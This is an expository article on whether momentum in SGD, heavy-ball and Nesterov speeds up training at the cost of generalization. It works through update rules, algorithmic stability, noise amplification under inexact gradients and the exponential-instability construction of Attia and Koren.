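# Does momentum speed up training at the cost of generalization?

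## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Momentum modifies gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all neural networks. Gradient descent lowers a model's error in steps, each of which moves the parameters (the numbers that define the model) in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With momentum, each step also repeats a fraction of the previous step. Boris Polyak introduced the method in 1964, and Yurii Nesterov published a variant in 1983. Adam and Muon, two popular optimizers for large-scale training, both use momentum.

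People use momentum mainly because it speeds up training. But a model with low error on its training examples is useful only if it also does well on examples it has never seen, which is called generalization. In *Train faster, generalize better*, Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016) suggested that momentum might speed up training at the expense of generalization. Their main subject was stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the direction of each step from a small random batch of training examples. They proved that, under certain conditions, a model that SGD trains in few steps cannot depend much on any single example, and they showed that weight decay, dropout and several other common techniques reduce this dependence further. They listed momentum among the open problems at the end of the paper.

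They reason that momentum reduces the number of steps SGD needs on convex problems, and that practitioners believe it also reduces the number needed to reach a low training error in neural networks. But they write that "it is not clear that momentum adds stability", where stability means that changing one training example has little effect on the trained model. In convex optimization, momentum methods are also less robust to noise than plain gradient methods, so "it is possible that momentum speeds up training but adversely impacts generalization."

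A function f is convex if f(u) ≥ f(v) + ∇f(v)·(u − v) for all points u and v. Its graph never dips below any of its tangents, so it has no valleys where an optimizer could get stuck above the lowest point. The losses of neural networks are not convex, so applying results about convex functions to them is already a leap. It is another leap to infer from robustness to "noise", meaning errors in the gradient, that training is insensitive to replacing an example. The two properties are related, because replacing an example changes some of the gradients, but a theorem about the first does not establish the second.

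The conjecture also seems to conflict with the title of its own paper. If faster training improves generalization, a faster method should generalize better. It would fail to do so only if each step increased the model's dependence on individual examples by enough to outweigh the benefit of taking fewer steps.

The belief about neural networks had experimental support by then. In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning*, Sutskever, Martens and colleagues (2013) trained deep autoencoders, networks that must reproduce their input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. Each run took 750,000 steps on batches of 200 examples. On the hardest of three tasks, the squared training error was 36.4 without momentum and 7.7 with the best momentum setting. They reported only training errors, so the experiment supports the part of the conjecture about speed but doesn't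 test the part about generalization.

### The update rules

Write θₜ for the parameters after t steps, g(θ) for the gradient of the loss at θ on the current batch, η for the learning rate (the size of the step) and β for the momentum coefficient, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, often 0.9. In the form that Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum in large-batch training*, use, the rules are:

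- SGD: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g(θₜ)
- Heavy-ball (Polyak) momentum: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g(θₜ) + β(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)
- Nesterov momentum: θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η g(θₜ + β(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)) + β(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

Nesterov's rule differs from Polyak's only in taking the gradient at a look-ahead point, a little further along the previous direction. Some papers multiply each new gradient by 1 − β before adding it in, so the same η gives a step 1 − β times as large, or one tenth as large at β = 0.9.

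To see what the rules do, suppose the training set is a list of n numbers, the model is a single number x, and the loss on a training number z is (x − z)²/2. The average loss is then a parabola with curvature 1 and its minimum at the mean of the list. If the mean is 0, the exact gradient is x. We start at x = 1 and use this gradient with η = 0.1 and β = 0.9.

All three methods take x to 0.9 on the first step, since there is no previous step to repeat. On the second step, SGD subtracts 0.1 × 0.9 and reaches 0.81. Heavy-ball momentum subtracts the same 0.09 and adds nine tenths of the previous move of −0.1, reaching 0.72. Nesterov momentum first looks ahead to 0.9 − 0.09 = 0.81, takes the gradient there, and moves by −0.081 − 0.09 to 0.729.

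| Step | SGD | Heavy-ball | Nesterov |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.720 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.486 | 0.518 |

After three steps momentum is well ahead. If the run continues, however, heavy-ball momentum passes the minimum at step five and reaches −0.60 at step nine, when SGD is at 0.39. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues, momentum oscillates like this in a direction with curvature λ when ηλ exceeds (1 − √β)², which is about 0.0026 for β = 0.9. Each step then multiplies the size of the oscillations by √β, or about 0.95, so they shrink more slowly than SGD's distance from the minimum, which is multiplied by 0.9 per step in this example.

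Momentum helps in flat directions. If the curvature is 0.001 instead of 1, SGD at the same learning rate needs about 6,900 steps to halve its distance from the minimum, and heavy-ball momentum needs about 690. Real losses have steep and flat directions at once, and the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature, measures this mismatch. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, which slows progress in the flattest. The online article *Why Momentum Really Works* derives the best achievable rates on a quadratic: each step multiplies the error by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) under gradient descent and by (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) under heavy-ball momentum. For κ = 100, gradient descent halves the error every 35 steps and momentum every 3.5. This is acceleration in the strict sense, and it requires exact gradients and values of η and β that fit the curvatures.

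### Training error, generalization gap and excess risk

Training error is the average loss on the n training examples. In theoretical work, test error is the expected loss on a new example from the same source. The generalization gap is test error minus training error. Hardt and colleagues subtract the other way round, which only flips the sign. Excess risk is the model's test error minus that of the best possible model of the same kind. This is what users care about, because it falls only when the model gets better on new data.

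Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, split it in two. Let w be the trained model and w⋆ the best possible one. Averaged over the draw of the training set and the randomness of training,

test(w) − test(w⋆) = (test(w) − train(w)) + (train(w) − train(w⋆)).

The equation comes from adding and subtracting train(w), then replacing test(w⋆) with train(w⋆). The replacement is valid because w⋆ does not depend on which examples are in the training set, so on average its training error equals its test error. The first bracket is the generalization gap. The second is the optimization error, which shrinks as training proceeds and can become negative, since a model that fits its training set closely may have lower training error than w⋆. *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Jin and Yu, 2018) instead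 measures optimization error against the model with the lowest training error, so it is never negative and the equation becomes an upper bound.

A model can have a larger gap between training and test error and still have a lower test error. Suppose the best possible model has an error of 0.10. One run stops early with a training error of 0.28 and a test error of 0.30, while another trains longer and ends at 0.05 and 0.20. The second run has a larger gap (0.15 against 0.02) but half the excess risk (0.10 against 0.20). Sutskever and colleagues found that under-trained autoencoders did badly on both the training set and the test set. So a proof that momentum widens the gap would not show that it harms the model. The two measures are guaranteed to rank runs the same way only when the training errors are equal, for instance when every run reaches zero training error.

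### Two things called stability

The usual tool for bounding the gap is algorithmic stability, which measures how little the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. The strict form is uniform stability. A training method is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets that differ in a single example, the two resulting models' losses on every possible example differ by at most ε, after averaging over the method's random choices. Lei and colleagues use a more lenient form, on-average model stability. It is the squared distance the parameters move when one example in a typical training set is replaced with a fresh one, averaged over the choice of which example to replace.

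Uniform stability limits the gap. To see why, suppose we train one model on the original set and a second on the same set with one example swapped for a fresh one. The loss on the fresh example is a test loss for the first model and a training loss for the second. If the method is ε-uniformly stable, these two losses differ by at most ε, and averaging over all the examples gives a gap of at most ε. A small gap does not imply uniform stability, because a method can be unstable on some contrived pair of training sets and still have a small gap on ordinary data.

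If one number in the earlier list is replaced, the mean moves by a small amount d. After three steps, this change has shifted the SGD model by 0.27d, the heavy-ball model by 0.51d and the Nesterov model by 0.48d. Each method has also covered that fraction of the distance to the minimum, because in this problem the model depends on the data only through the mean it moves towards. Here momentum is less stable because it is faster. At step nine this explanation no longer works. The heavy-ball model has overshot and is further from the minimum than the SGD model, and the change has shifted it by 1.60d, compared with d for the exact minimizer.

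The stability limit is the largest learning rate, or for a given learning rate the largest curvature, at which training does not diverge. Despite its name, it does not measure how much a model depends on single examples, since a network can memorize its whole training set while training stays far from diverging. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits for exact gradients as a curvature of 2/η for gradient descent, 2(1 + β)/η for heavy-ball momentum and 2(1 + β)/(η(1 + 2β)) for Nesterov momentum. At η = 0.1 and β = 0.9 these come to 20, 38 and about 13.6. In the paper's experiments on small image classifiers, heavy-ball momentum lowered the limit when the batches were small. The curvature measured on the batches levelled off near 2(1 − β)/η, which would be 2 at these settings.

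### Three views and what divides them

Those who hold that momentum speeds up training but worsens generalization rely mostly on theorems about convex losses. Chen and colleagues proved that the worst-case sum of uniform stability and optimization error has a lower bound that depends on the amount of data, and concluded that a faster algorithm has to be less stable. Attia and Koren (2021), in *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent*, showed that the uniform stability of Nesterov's method can deteriorate exponentially with the number of steps, whereas for plain gradient methods it typically deteriorates linearly. *On the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum* (2018) starts from the 2016 conjecture and proposes using momentum only early in training as a remedy.

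A rival view is that momentum mostly acts as a larger learning rate. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (Wang, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) proves that at small learning rates, SGD with momentum behaves like plain SGD with the learning rate η/(1 − β). It also finds that momentum has little benefit for either training or generalization in several practical settings. The paper makes an exception for large batches, where training with momentum stays stable at learning rates that make plain SGD unstable.

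Jelassi and Li (2022) argue in *Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning* that momentum makes models generalize better. Their image classifiers reached higher test accuracy with momentum, most clearly when every step used the whole training set. The advantage disappeared on synthetic examples drawn from a normal distribution, so they do not claim that momentum helps on all data.

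Momentum can trade generalization for speed only if it saves training steps, and much of the disagreement is about whether it does so once the gradients are noisy. Sutskever and colleagues quote the standard convex rates, in which the error after T steps is of order L/T + σ/√T for SGD and L/T² + σ/√T for an accelerated method, where L is the smoothness of the loss and σ is the size of the noise. Momentum improves only the first term, so it should help early in training and stop helping once noise dominates. Larger batches reduce the noise, and in the model that Wang, Huang and colleagues analyse, momentum makes error fall faster with the amount of data only when the batch exceeds a certain size.

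When momentum reduces the number of training steps needed, the shorter training may make up for the stability lost by using momentum. A model's dependence on single examples builds up over training, and if a method reaches a low training error sooner, training can stop sooner. Whether this fully offsets the loss depends on how fast the dependence grows per step and on whether people stop earlier in practice.

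The answer also depends on what an experimenter holds fixed when comparing runs with and without momentum. Lei and colleagues found that momentum worsens their bound on stability by a factor of the order of 1/(1 − β)^1.5, about 32 at β = 0.9, when both runs use the same learning rate η. If η/(1 − β) is the same instead, momentum does not worsen the bound in long runs, except through any difference in the training losses along the way. Jelassi and Li fixed neither quantity. They searched for the best learning rate for each method separately and compared the resulting test accuracies.

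## The case for a trade-off: accelerated methods amplify noise in convex optimization

The belief that momentum methods are less robust to noise than plain gradient methods comes from convex optimization. Devolder, Glineur and Nesterov made it precise in *First-order methods of smooth convex optimization with inexact oracle* (2014), which analyzes how well a method does when every gradient it uses is slightly wrong. They assumed the worst case, in which the error at each step points in the most harmful direction. Later researchers studied random errors, which are closer to what small batches of training examples produce, and found that momentum can amplify noise either more or less than gradient descent does, depending mostly on how fast one runs it.

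### Worst-case errors

An oracle, in this literature, is whatever supplies a method with function values and gradients. It is inexact with error δ if at every point y it returns a value v and a gradient g such that, for every x,

0 ≤ f(x) − v − g·(x − y) ≤ (L/2)|x − y|² + δ.

With δ = 0, the left inequality is the convexity condition from the previous section, and the right one bounds the gap between f and its tangent by a parabola of curvature L. A positive δ allows the tangent to be somewhat misplaced or tilted.

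Let R be the distance from the starting point to the minimum. A survey of Nesterov's work, *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), gives these bounds on the error in f after T steps, up to constant factors:

- Gradient descent: LR²/T + δ
- Nesterov's fast gradient method: LR²/T² + Tδ

Gradient descent's error levels off at δ, the accuracy of its oracle, however long it runs. The accelerated method reduces its starting error faster but adds roughly another δ of error with every step. According to the survey, a lower bound shows that no accelerated method can improve on this linear accumulation.

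If LR² = 1, δ = 0.000001 and constants are ignored, the bound for the fast method is lowest after 126 steps, at 0.00019. The bound for gradient descent is still 0.0079 at that point and does not reach 0.00019 until about step 5,300. The two bounds cross at 1,000 steps. After 100,000 steps, the bound is 0.00001 for gradient descent and 0.1 for the fast method. So acceleration is still useful with inexact gradients if one stops early enough.

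Intermediate methods have bounds of the form LR²/T^(1+p) + T^p·δ, where p is any value between 0 (gradient descent) and 1 (the fast method). With p = 1/2, the bound at 1,000 steps is 0.00006, about 16 times lower than at either extreme.

How much the errors accumulate depends on the weight each one carries in the final bound. In the standard analysis of gradient descent, the bound contains the average of the errors, so T errors of size δ contribute δ. The weights are much larger in the fast gradient method. *Proximal bundle algorithms for nonsmooth convex optimization via fast gradient smooth methods* (2020) shows that they rise from step to step and reach 1 for the most recent error. An error made at step i out of T has a weight of roughly (i/T)², so the total is about Tδ/3. The method is fast because each gradient keeps moving the parameters for many steps, and any error in the gradient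 does the same.

Gradient errors therefore matter little early in the run and a lot late in it, so a method can keep its accelerated convergence if the gradients become more accurate as the run goes on. Liu and Davanloo Tajbakhsh (2024), in *Nonasymptotic Analysis of Accelerated Methods With Inexact Oracle Under Absolute Error Bound*, derive how accurate each gradient should be for the accumulated error to stay below the part of the bound that vanishes as T grows.

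If the loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some m > 0 everywhere, the accumulated error is bounded. *Robust Accelerated Gradient Methods for Smooth Strongly Convex Functions* (Aybat, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues, 2018) cites Devolder's doctoral thesis for a bound of about √κ·δ for the accelerated method, compared with δ for gradient descent. When the condition number κ is 10,000, the accelerated method's bound is about 100 times larger.

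The thesis also covers random errors, for which acceleration's disadvantage largely disappears. With suitably decreasing step sizes, both methods reach the convex rates given in the previous section, where the noise term is the same with and without acceleration. Random errors with mean zero partly cancel, whereas the worst-case analysis must include errors that all push in the same direction. The random case is relevant to the 2016 conjecture because the errors in random-batch gradients average to zero.

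### Errors proportional to the gradient

Lessard, Recht and Packard (2014) analysed worst-case gradient errors whose size is at most a fixed fraction of the gradient. These errors shrink to zero at the minimum, so a method that converges still reaches it exactly, but they can slow convergence or cause divergence.

The simplest error of this kind makes every gradient too large by a fraction q. On a quadratic, this is equivalent to multiplying the curvature by 1 + q, so the stability limits from the previous section give the largest q each method can tolerate. Gradient descent with η = 1/L, where L is the largest curvature, stays stable until q reaches 100%. Nesterov momentum with the same η and β = 0.98 diverges once q exceeds 34%. Nesterov's method is therefore less stable under this error, and errors that vary from step to step could do more damage than a constant one.

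But the order changes if both methods use the settings that make them converge fastest. At κ = 10,000, gradient descent and heavy-ball momentum then tolerate an excess of only 0.01%, while Nesterov momentum tolerates 0.4%. Much of the fragility comes from running close to the stability limit, with or without momentum. Aybat and colleagues cite Lessard, Recht and Packard for the related observation that gradient descent becomes more robust as its step size gets smaller.

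Lessard later helped design Robust Momentum for this type of error. A single setting adjusts it from a fast accelerated method to gradient descent with η = 1/L. In *The Speed–Robustness Trade-Off for First-Order Methods with Additive Gradient Noise*, Van Scoy and Lessard (2021) found that Robust Momentum does less well when the noise does not shrink near the minimum.

### The steady error under random noise

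Noise that persists at the minimum is called additive. In the simplest model, the gradient at each step is off by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ², independent of the parameters and all earlier steps. Real batch noise is more complicated, and a later section covers how it changes with batch size. With a constant learning rate, additive noise makes the parameters jitter around the minimum instead of settling there, whichever of the three methods is used. The variance of this jitter measures noise amplification.

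On a quadratic, each direction of curvature can be treated separately. Let xₜ be the distance from the minimum in a direction with curvature λ, and let u² be the variance of the noise that lands on x at each step. If the noise enters through the gradient, u = ησ, because the learning rate multiplies the noise along with the gradient. Gradient descent follows

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)xₜ + noise.

Once the jitter is steady, its variance V is the same before and after a step, so V = (1 − ηλ)²V + u². Solving for V gives

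V = u² / (ηλ(2 − ηλ)).

Heavy-ball momentum follows a recursion over two steps:

xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ − β·xₜ₋₁ + noise, with a = 1 + β − ηλ.

Now we also need C, the average product of two successive distances. Multiplying the recursion by xₜ and averaging gives C = aV − βC, so C = aV/(1 + β). Squaring the recursion and averaging gives V = a²V + β²V − 2aβC + u². Substituting C and simplifying,

V = u²(1 + β) / ((1 − β)·ηλ·(2(1 + β) − ηλ)).

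These are the formulas in Theorem 1 of Mohammadi, Razaviyayn and Jovanović (2019), *Robustness of accelerated first-order algorithms for strongly convex optimization problems*. For Nesterov momentum, the same theorem gives

V = u²(1 + β(1 − ηλ)) / (ηλ·(1 − β(1 − ηλ))·(2(1 + β) − (1 + 2β)ηλ)).

All three reduce to the same expression at β = 0. The last factor in each denominator is zero at that method's stability limit, so the jitter grows without bound as the method approaches the limit. Far below the limit, with noise in the gradient, gradient descent has V ≈ ησ²/(2λ). Heavy-ball momentum has V ≈ ησ²/(2λ(1 − β)), the same as gradient descent at the effective learning rate η/(1 − β).

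### A worked case with κ = 10,000

On a quadratic loss with curvature L = 1 in one direction and m = 0.0001 in the other, gradient descent converges fastest with a learning rate of η = 2/(L + m) ≈ 2.00. Heavy-ball momentum converges fastest with η = 4/(√L + √m)² ≈ 3.92 and a momentum coefficient of β = ((√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1))² ≈ 0.961, where κ = L/m.

With exact gradients, gradient descent multiplies the error by 0.9998 per step and heavy-ball momentum by 0.9802. At these rates, cutting the error a millionfold takes about 69,000 steps of gradient descent and about 690 of heavy-ball momentum. The 690 figure is somewhat too low because, at exactly these settings, the momentum error also contains a factor that grows with the number of steps. A run that starts from rest needs about 830 steps in the flat direction and 1,070 in the steep one.

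Heavy-ball momentum's η is 1 + β times that of gradient descent. When this is substituted into the formulas, everything that depends on λ cancels. If equal noise is added directly to the parameters, as rounding might cause, momentum's variance is therefore 1/(1 − β²), or 13.0, times that of gradient descent in every direction.

If the noise enters through the gradient, heavy-ball momentum's larger learning rate also amplifies it. The noise variance per step rises by a factor of (1 + β)², or 3.84, and the ratio of the variances around the minimum becomes (1 + β)/(1 − β), or 50.0, which is the relevant figure for training. The typical distance from the minimum is the square root of the variance, so it is about seven times larger under heavy-ball momentum.

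In terms of κ, the ratio for gradient noise is (κ + 1)/(2√κ), or roughly √κ/2. The speed-up is about √κ, so the noise amplification grows roughly in proportion to it.

Mohammadi and colleagues proved that no other settings avoid the penalty while keeping the method fast. If η and β give heavy-ball or Nesterov momentum an accelerated rate, meaning the error shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − c/√κ per step for some constant c, then a fixed amount of noise on the parameters produces a variance of at least order κ^1.5. For gradient descent with ordinary settings and a fixed number of directions, the variance is of order κ.

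For heavy-ball momentum, they also give a bound with explicit constants, V/(1 − ρ) ≥ u²((κ + 1)/8)², where V is now summed over the directions and ρ is the factor by which the error shrinks per step. In the worked case, with u = 1, any heavy-ball method as fast as the tuned one must have a variance of at least about 31,000. The tuned method's variance is 65,000, so better settings could at most roughly halve it.

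Compared with gradient descent, heavy-ball momentum amplifies noise by the same factor in every direction, whereas Nesterov momentum amplifies it mainly in flat directions. In simulations of 100,000 noisy steps on a loss with κ = 20,000, Mohammadi and colleagues saw the heavy-ball iterates spread out in all directions, while Nesterov's stretched along the flat one. When only a few of a problem's many directions are flat, the total variance under Nesterov momentum can be of the same order as under gradient descent. They give a family of networks of communicating computers as an example.

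They also extended the comparison from quadratics to all smooth and strongly convex losses. With textbook settings, the worst-case variance is of order κ for gradient descent and κ^1.5 for Nesterov momentum. They left out heavy-ball momentum because no one has proved that it accelerates on such losses in general.

### Distance from the minimum or height above it

Aybat and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion at about the same time. They measured robustness by how far the loss stays above its minimum, while Mohammadi and colleagues measured how far the parameters stay from their optimal values. When Aybat and colleagues chose η and β to give the best robustness at a required speed, Nesterov momentum could match gradient descent's speed with a smaller steady loss, or match its steady loss at a higher speed.

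In one experiment, Aybat and colleagues used a quadratic with 100 directions and a condition number of about 21. The problem resembled an example in *Robustness versus acceleration* (2014) by Moritz Hardt, first author of the 2016 paper that proposed the trade-off. In Hardt's example, Nesterov's method with standard settings performed poorly under random noise. By retuning the settings, Aybat and colleagues made the method both faster and more robust than gradient descent on their version of the problem. They found a similar advantage in logistic regression, a simple classification method, on 2,000 synthetic examples with noise added to the gradients.

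Mohammadi and colleagues replied that the result was "not surprising", because gradient descent is Nesterov's method with β = 0. The best setting of Nesterov's method therefore can't be worse than the best setting of gradient descent. They also objected to measuring error by the loss, which weights the squared error in each direction by its curvature, so a large error in a flat direction barely raises it. If the curvature is 0.0001, being 100 units from the minimum in that direction raises the loss by only 0.5.

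Both sides' formulas give the same numbers for the same settings. The table applies them to the worked example, with gradient noise of variance 1. The last two columns give the mean squared distance from the minimum and the average amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, once the jitter reaches a steady level.

| Method and setting | η | β | Steps for a millionfold cut | Squared distance | Excess loss |
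|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, fastest | 2.00 | 0 | 69,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Heavy-ball, fastest | 3.92 | 0.961 | 690 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Nesterov, fastest | 1.33 | 0.977 | 1,190 | 290,000 | 37 |
| Gradient descent, η = 1/L | 1.00 | 0 | 138,000 | 5,000 | 0.75 |
| Nesterov, η = 1/L | 1.00 | 0.980 | 1,370 | 251,000 | 13 |
| Nesterov, slowed down | 0.0001 | 0.9998 | 138,000 | 2,500 | 0.21 |

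In the first three rows, Nesterov momentum is about 15 times worse than gradient descent by distance and about 137 times better by loss. The loss comparison makes Nesterov momentum look better than it is, because gradient descent at its fastest setting is so close to its stability limit that it oscillates wildly in the steep direction, which causes nearly all of its excess loss. Halving gradient descent's learning rate doubles the number of steps but cuts its excess loss from 5,000 to 0.75, well below that of either fast version of Nesterov momentum.

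The last row supports the result of Aybat and colleagues. When Nesterov momentum is slowed to the speed of gradient descent with η = 1/L, it is better on both measures. This is compatible with the theorem of Mohammadi and colleagues, which is about accelerated rates, because the rate here is not accelerated.

The best measure for judging generalization depends on the shape of the loss on new data. Excess risk is a difference in loss, which favours the measure that Aybat and colleagues used. If the training loss and the expected loss on new examples have similar curvature, large errors in flat directions do little harm. With a finite training set, however, a direction that is flat for the training examples may be less flat for new ones. If the flat direction in the worked case had a curvature of 0.01 on new data instead of 0.0001, the jitter with η = 1/L would raise the test loss by about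 25 under gradient descent and about 1,260 under Nesterov momentum. In that case, distance from the minimum would be the better guide.

### The best available trade-off

Van Scoy and Lessard asked which methods give the least noise at each speed. They considered every method that, like heavy-ball and Nesterov momentum, remembers only the previous step, and described each by three numbers: η, β and how far ahead it takes the gradient. For quadratics, they found a family of heavy-ball settings with a single dial, the factor ρ by which the error shrinks per step:

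η = (1 − ρ)²/m and β = ρ².

This family's steady-state squared error is σ²(1 − ρ⁴)/(m²(1 + ρ)⁴) per direction in the worst case, compared with σ²(1 − ρ)/(m²(1 + ρ)) for gradient descent with the same ρ. A search over about 20 million combinations of the three numbers, at condition numbers of 10 and 100, found nothing better than this family. Its fastest member is the tuned heavy-ball method from the worked case.

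Dividing one formula by the other shows that when convergence is slow (ρ close to 1), heavy-ball momentum has half the squared error of gradient descent at the same speed. In the worked case, heavy-ball momentum with η = 0.0004 and β = 0.9996 is as fast as the fastest gradient descent, and its worst-case squared error is 5,000 per direction instead of 10,000. If its squared error is allowed to reach 10,000 too, it needs about 35,000 steps for the millionfold cut instead of 69,000. So if momentum may not add any noise, its speed advantage shrinks from a factor of a hundred to a factor of two. Each further doubling of the speed roughly doubles the squared error.

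Mohammadi, Razaviyayn and Jovanović (2022), in *Tradeoffs between convergence rate and noise amplification for momentum-based accelerated optimization algorithms*, extended this kind of trade-off to the whole three-parameter family on quadratics. They showed that the steady variance multiplied by the settling time, 1/(1 − ρ), can't fall below a constant times κ². The settling time is proportional to the number of steps a method needs. If the noise is in the gradient, running the method slowly enough makes the steady variance as small as one likes, because a smaller learning rate also shrinks the noise. But if the noise is added directly to the parameters, a method slower than ordinary gradient descent accumulates more of it the slower it gets.

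Momentum helps less on losses that are not quadratic. Van Scoy and Lessard also studied a class of functions that only have to curve upwards as seen from their minimum, so some of them are non-convex. In the worst case over this class, no method of their general type converges faster than gradient descent. Momentum can still lower the noise slightly, but this gain disappears as κ grows.

These comparisons assume that η and β stay constant. People usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which removes much of the steady error. Van Scoy and Lessard note that no method can make the expected squared error fall faster than 1/t in the long run, and that gradient descent with a learning rate proportional to 1/t already achieves this. Momentum can still improve the early phase, when the error is large compared with the noise. One can run the momentum method fast at first and then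 slow it down, so that the amplified noise is only temporary.

### Noise in the gradients and changes in the data

These results concern how additive noise raises the optimization error. They don't measure the generalization gap, which depends on how much a model changes when one training example is replaced. Momentum can affect the error and the gap by very different amounts, even on the same quadratic.

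We can see this by training two models with the same random batches, on training sets that differ in one example. Suppose the swap changes that example's gradient in a given direction by a fixed amount c, and so changes the gradient of a batch of B examples containing it by c/B. All other noise is identical in the two runs, so it cancels in the difference between them. This leaves a push of size c/B on the steps whose batch contains the swapped example, a fraction B/n of all steps.

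The push averages c/n per step, which moves the minimum by c/(nλ). Every method that converges ends up with this shift on average, whatever its η and β, so noise amplification does not affect it.

However, the timing of the pushes is random, and this randomness acts like noise in the gradient with a variance of about c²/(nB). Momentum amplifies it as it does other noise. In the flat direction of the worked case, with 50,000 examples and batches of 100, the randomness adds 5% to the squared difference between the two models under gradient descent and 250% under heavy-ball momentum. Momentum makes the total squared difference about 3.3 times larger, far less than the factor of 50 by which it amplifies noise.

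The noise amplification factor therefore can't be used to estimate the effect of swapping one training example. The calculation assumes a quadratic loss and a run long enough for the jitter to reach a steady level. Most training stops earlier, while the difference between the models trained with and without the swap is still growing.

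## The case for a trade-off: momentum makes a model depend more on single examples

Hardt, Recht and Singer suspected that momentum speeds up training but makes a model depend more on single examples. This dependence can be measured by how far apart two runs end up when their training sets differ in one example. They proved that this distance grows slowly for plain SGD on convex losses. Their proof fails for momentum, and on some specially built convex losses the distance grows much faster with momentum. It is less clear whether this happens on ordinary data, and whether momentum itself is responsible or only the larger movement it causes.

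### Why SGD is stable on convex losses

Suppose two SGD runs start from the same parameters and use training sets that differ only in the example at one position. At every step, both runs draw the example at the same position in their sets. Hardt and colleagues track the distance d between the two runs' parameters and distinguish two cases.

Usually the runs draw an example that both sets contain. They then take a gradient step on the same function from slightly different points. If the function is convex with curvature at most L, and η is at most 2/L, this step never pushes them apart. On a parabola with curvature λ, the step multiplies the distance by |1 − ηλ|, which is at most 1. For other convex functions, let u and v be the two points and h the difference between the gradients there. Smooth convex functions satisfy h·(u − v) ≥ |h|²/L, so the squared distance after the step is

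|u − v − ηh|² = |u − v|² − 2ηh·(u − v) + η²|h|² ≤ |u − v|² − η(2/L − η)|h|².

With probability 1/n, the runs draw the position where the sets differ, and their gradients may then have nothing in common. If no example ever produces a gradient longer than G, each run moves by at most ηG, so the distance grows by at most 2ηG. Averaged over both cases, the expected distance grows by at most 2ηG/n per step. The losses of two models on any example differ by at most G times the distance between them, which gives

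uniform stability ≤ (2G²/n) × (sum of the learning rates over all steps).

Larger batches do not change the bound, because they contain the swapped example more often but dilute its influence in proportion.

With one example per step and a constant learning rate, the bound is 2G²η per pass over the data. For G = 1 and η = 0.01, it is 0.02 after one pass and 2 after 100 passes. More data does not lower these figures, because each pass then has more steps. Training for many passes with a gap that still vanishes as n grows requires lowering the learning rate.

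The bound improves if every example's loss has a curvature of at least m. Each shared step then brings the runs closer together, and the bound is 2G²/(mn) however long training lasts. On non-convex losses, a shared step can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + ηL. Hardt and colleagues handle this case using the fact that the runs are identical until they first draw the swapped example. If the learning rate falls as c/t, the steps are usually small by then, and the bound grows as T^(Lc/(Lc+1))/n, or √T/n when Lc = 1.

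### How momentum pushes two runs apart

With momentum, the next step depends on the previous position as well as the current one. Two runs at the same point can therefore move apart if they arrived there at different speeds.

In the example from the first section, the curvature is 1, η = 0.1 and β = 0.9. Suppose the two runs are identical until they draw the swapped example, which leaves them a distance of 1 apart, and that they use the same examples afterwards. Under SGD the distance falls to 0.9, 0.81 and so on. Under heavy-ball momentum it grows to 1.8, 2.34 and 2.59 before it shrinks. If the loss is flat, the distance stays at 1 under SGD but rises towards 10 under momentum.

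The growth stops in both cases because the curvature never changes. In training it does change, because a convex loss that isn't quadratic curves more in some places than in others, and each example has its own curvature. Attia and Koren give a simple pattern of curvatures that makes the distance grow without limit, although none of those curvatures would do so if held constant. They use Nesterov momentum with β = 0.9 and repeat two flat steps and one steep step, on which ηλ = 1.

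Suppose the runs are 1 apart when they reach a steep step, which takes both to the bottom of the same parabola. The distance is now zero, but the run that was behind has moved 1 further. Momentum carries it 0.9 ahead on the next step and another 0.81 ahead on the one after, so the runs reach the next steep step 1.71 apart, in the opposite order. Each three-step cycle multiplies the distance by 1.71, so it is 214 after 30 steps and about 46,000 after 60. Gradient descent without momentum would leave the distance unchanged on the flat steps and reduce it to zero on the steep ones.

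### Exponential instability of Nesterov's method

A bad pattern of curvatures matters for training only if some convex loss produces it, and Attia and Koren built one that does. Their loss is a long downhill slope, straight except for short curved intervals. Two runs of Nesterov's method travel down it, starting a tiny distance ε apart. Each curved interval exactly spans the gap between the two runs at a chosen step. The run behind is at the upper end of the interval, where the slope is steeper, so it gets a bigger push. On the next straight stretch, it overtakes the other run and builds a larger lead than the other had. The next curved interval is longer, to span this wider gap, and there the runs change roles again.

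With η = 1/L, the intervals come about every ten steps, and the distance between the runs at least triples from each to the next. Attia and Koren apply this growth to training data by giving nearly all n examples this function as their loss. Swapping one of the remaining examples shifts the first step by an amount of order 1/n and has no direct effect on later steps. The uniform stability after T steps is then of order e^(cT)/n, for some constant c, until the runs are a fixed distance apart. With 50,000 examples and η = 1/L, the runs reach that distance in at most about 150 steps, each using the whole training set.

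The table shows how the effect of a small change grows with the number of steps T when η is of order 1/L.

| Method | Loss | Distance after starting ε apart | Uniform stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | smooth, convex | order ε | order T/n |
| Nesterov | convex quadratic | at most order Tε | order T²/n |
| Nesterov | smooth, convex | ε·e^(cT) | e^(cT)/n |

Chen, Jin and Yu proved the T²/n rate for quadratics and conjectured that it holds for all smooth convex losses. Attia and Koren's example disproves the conjecture.

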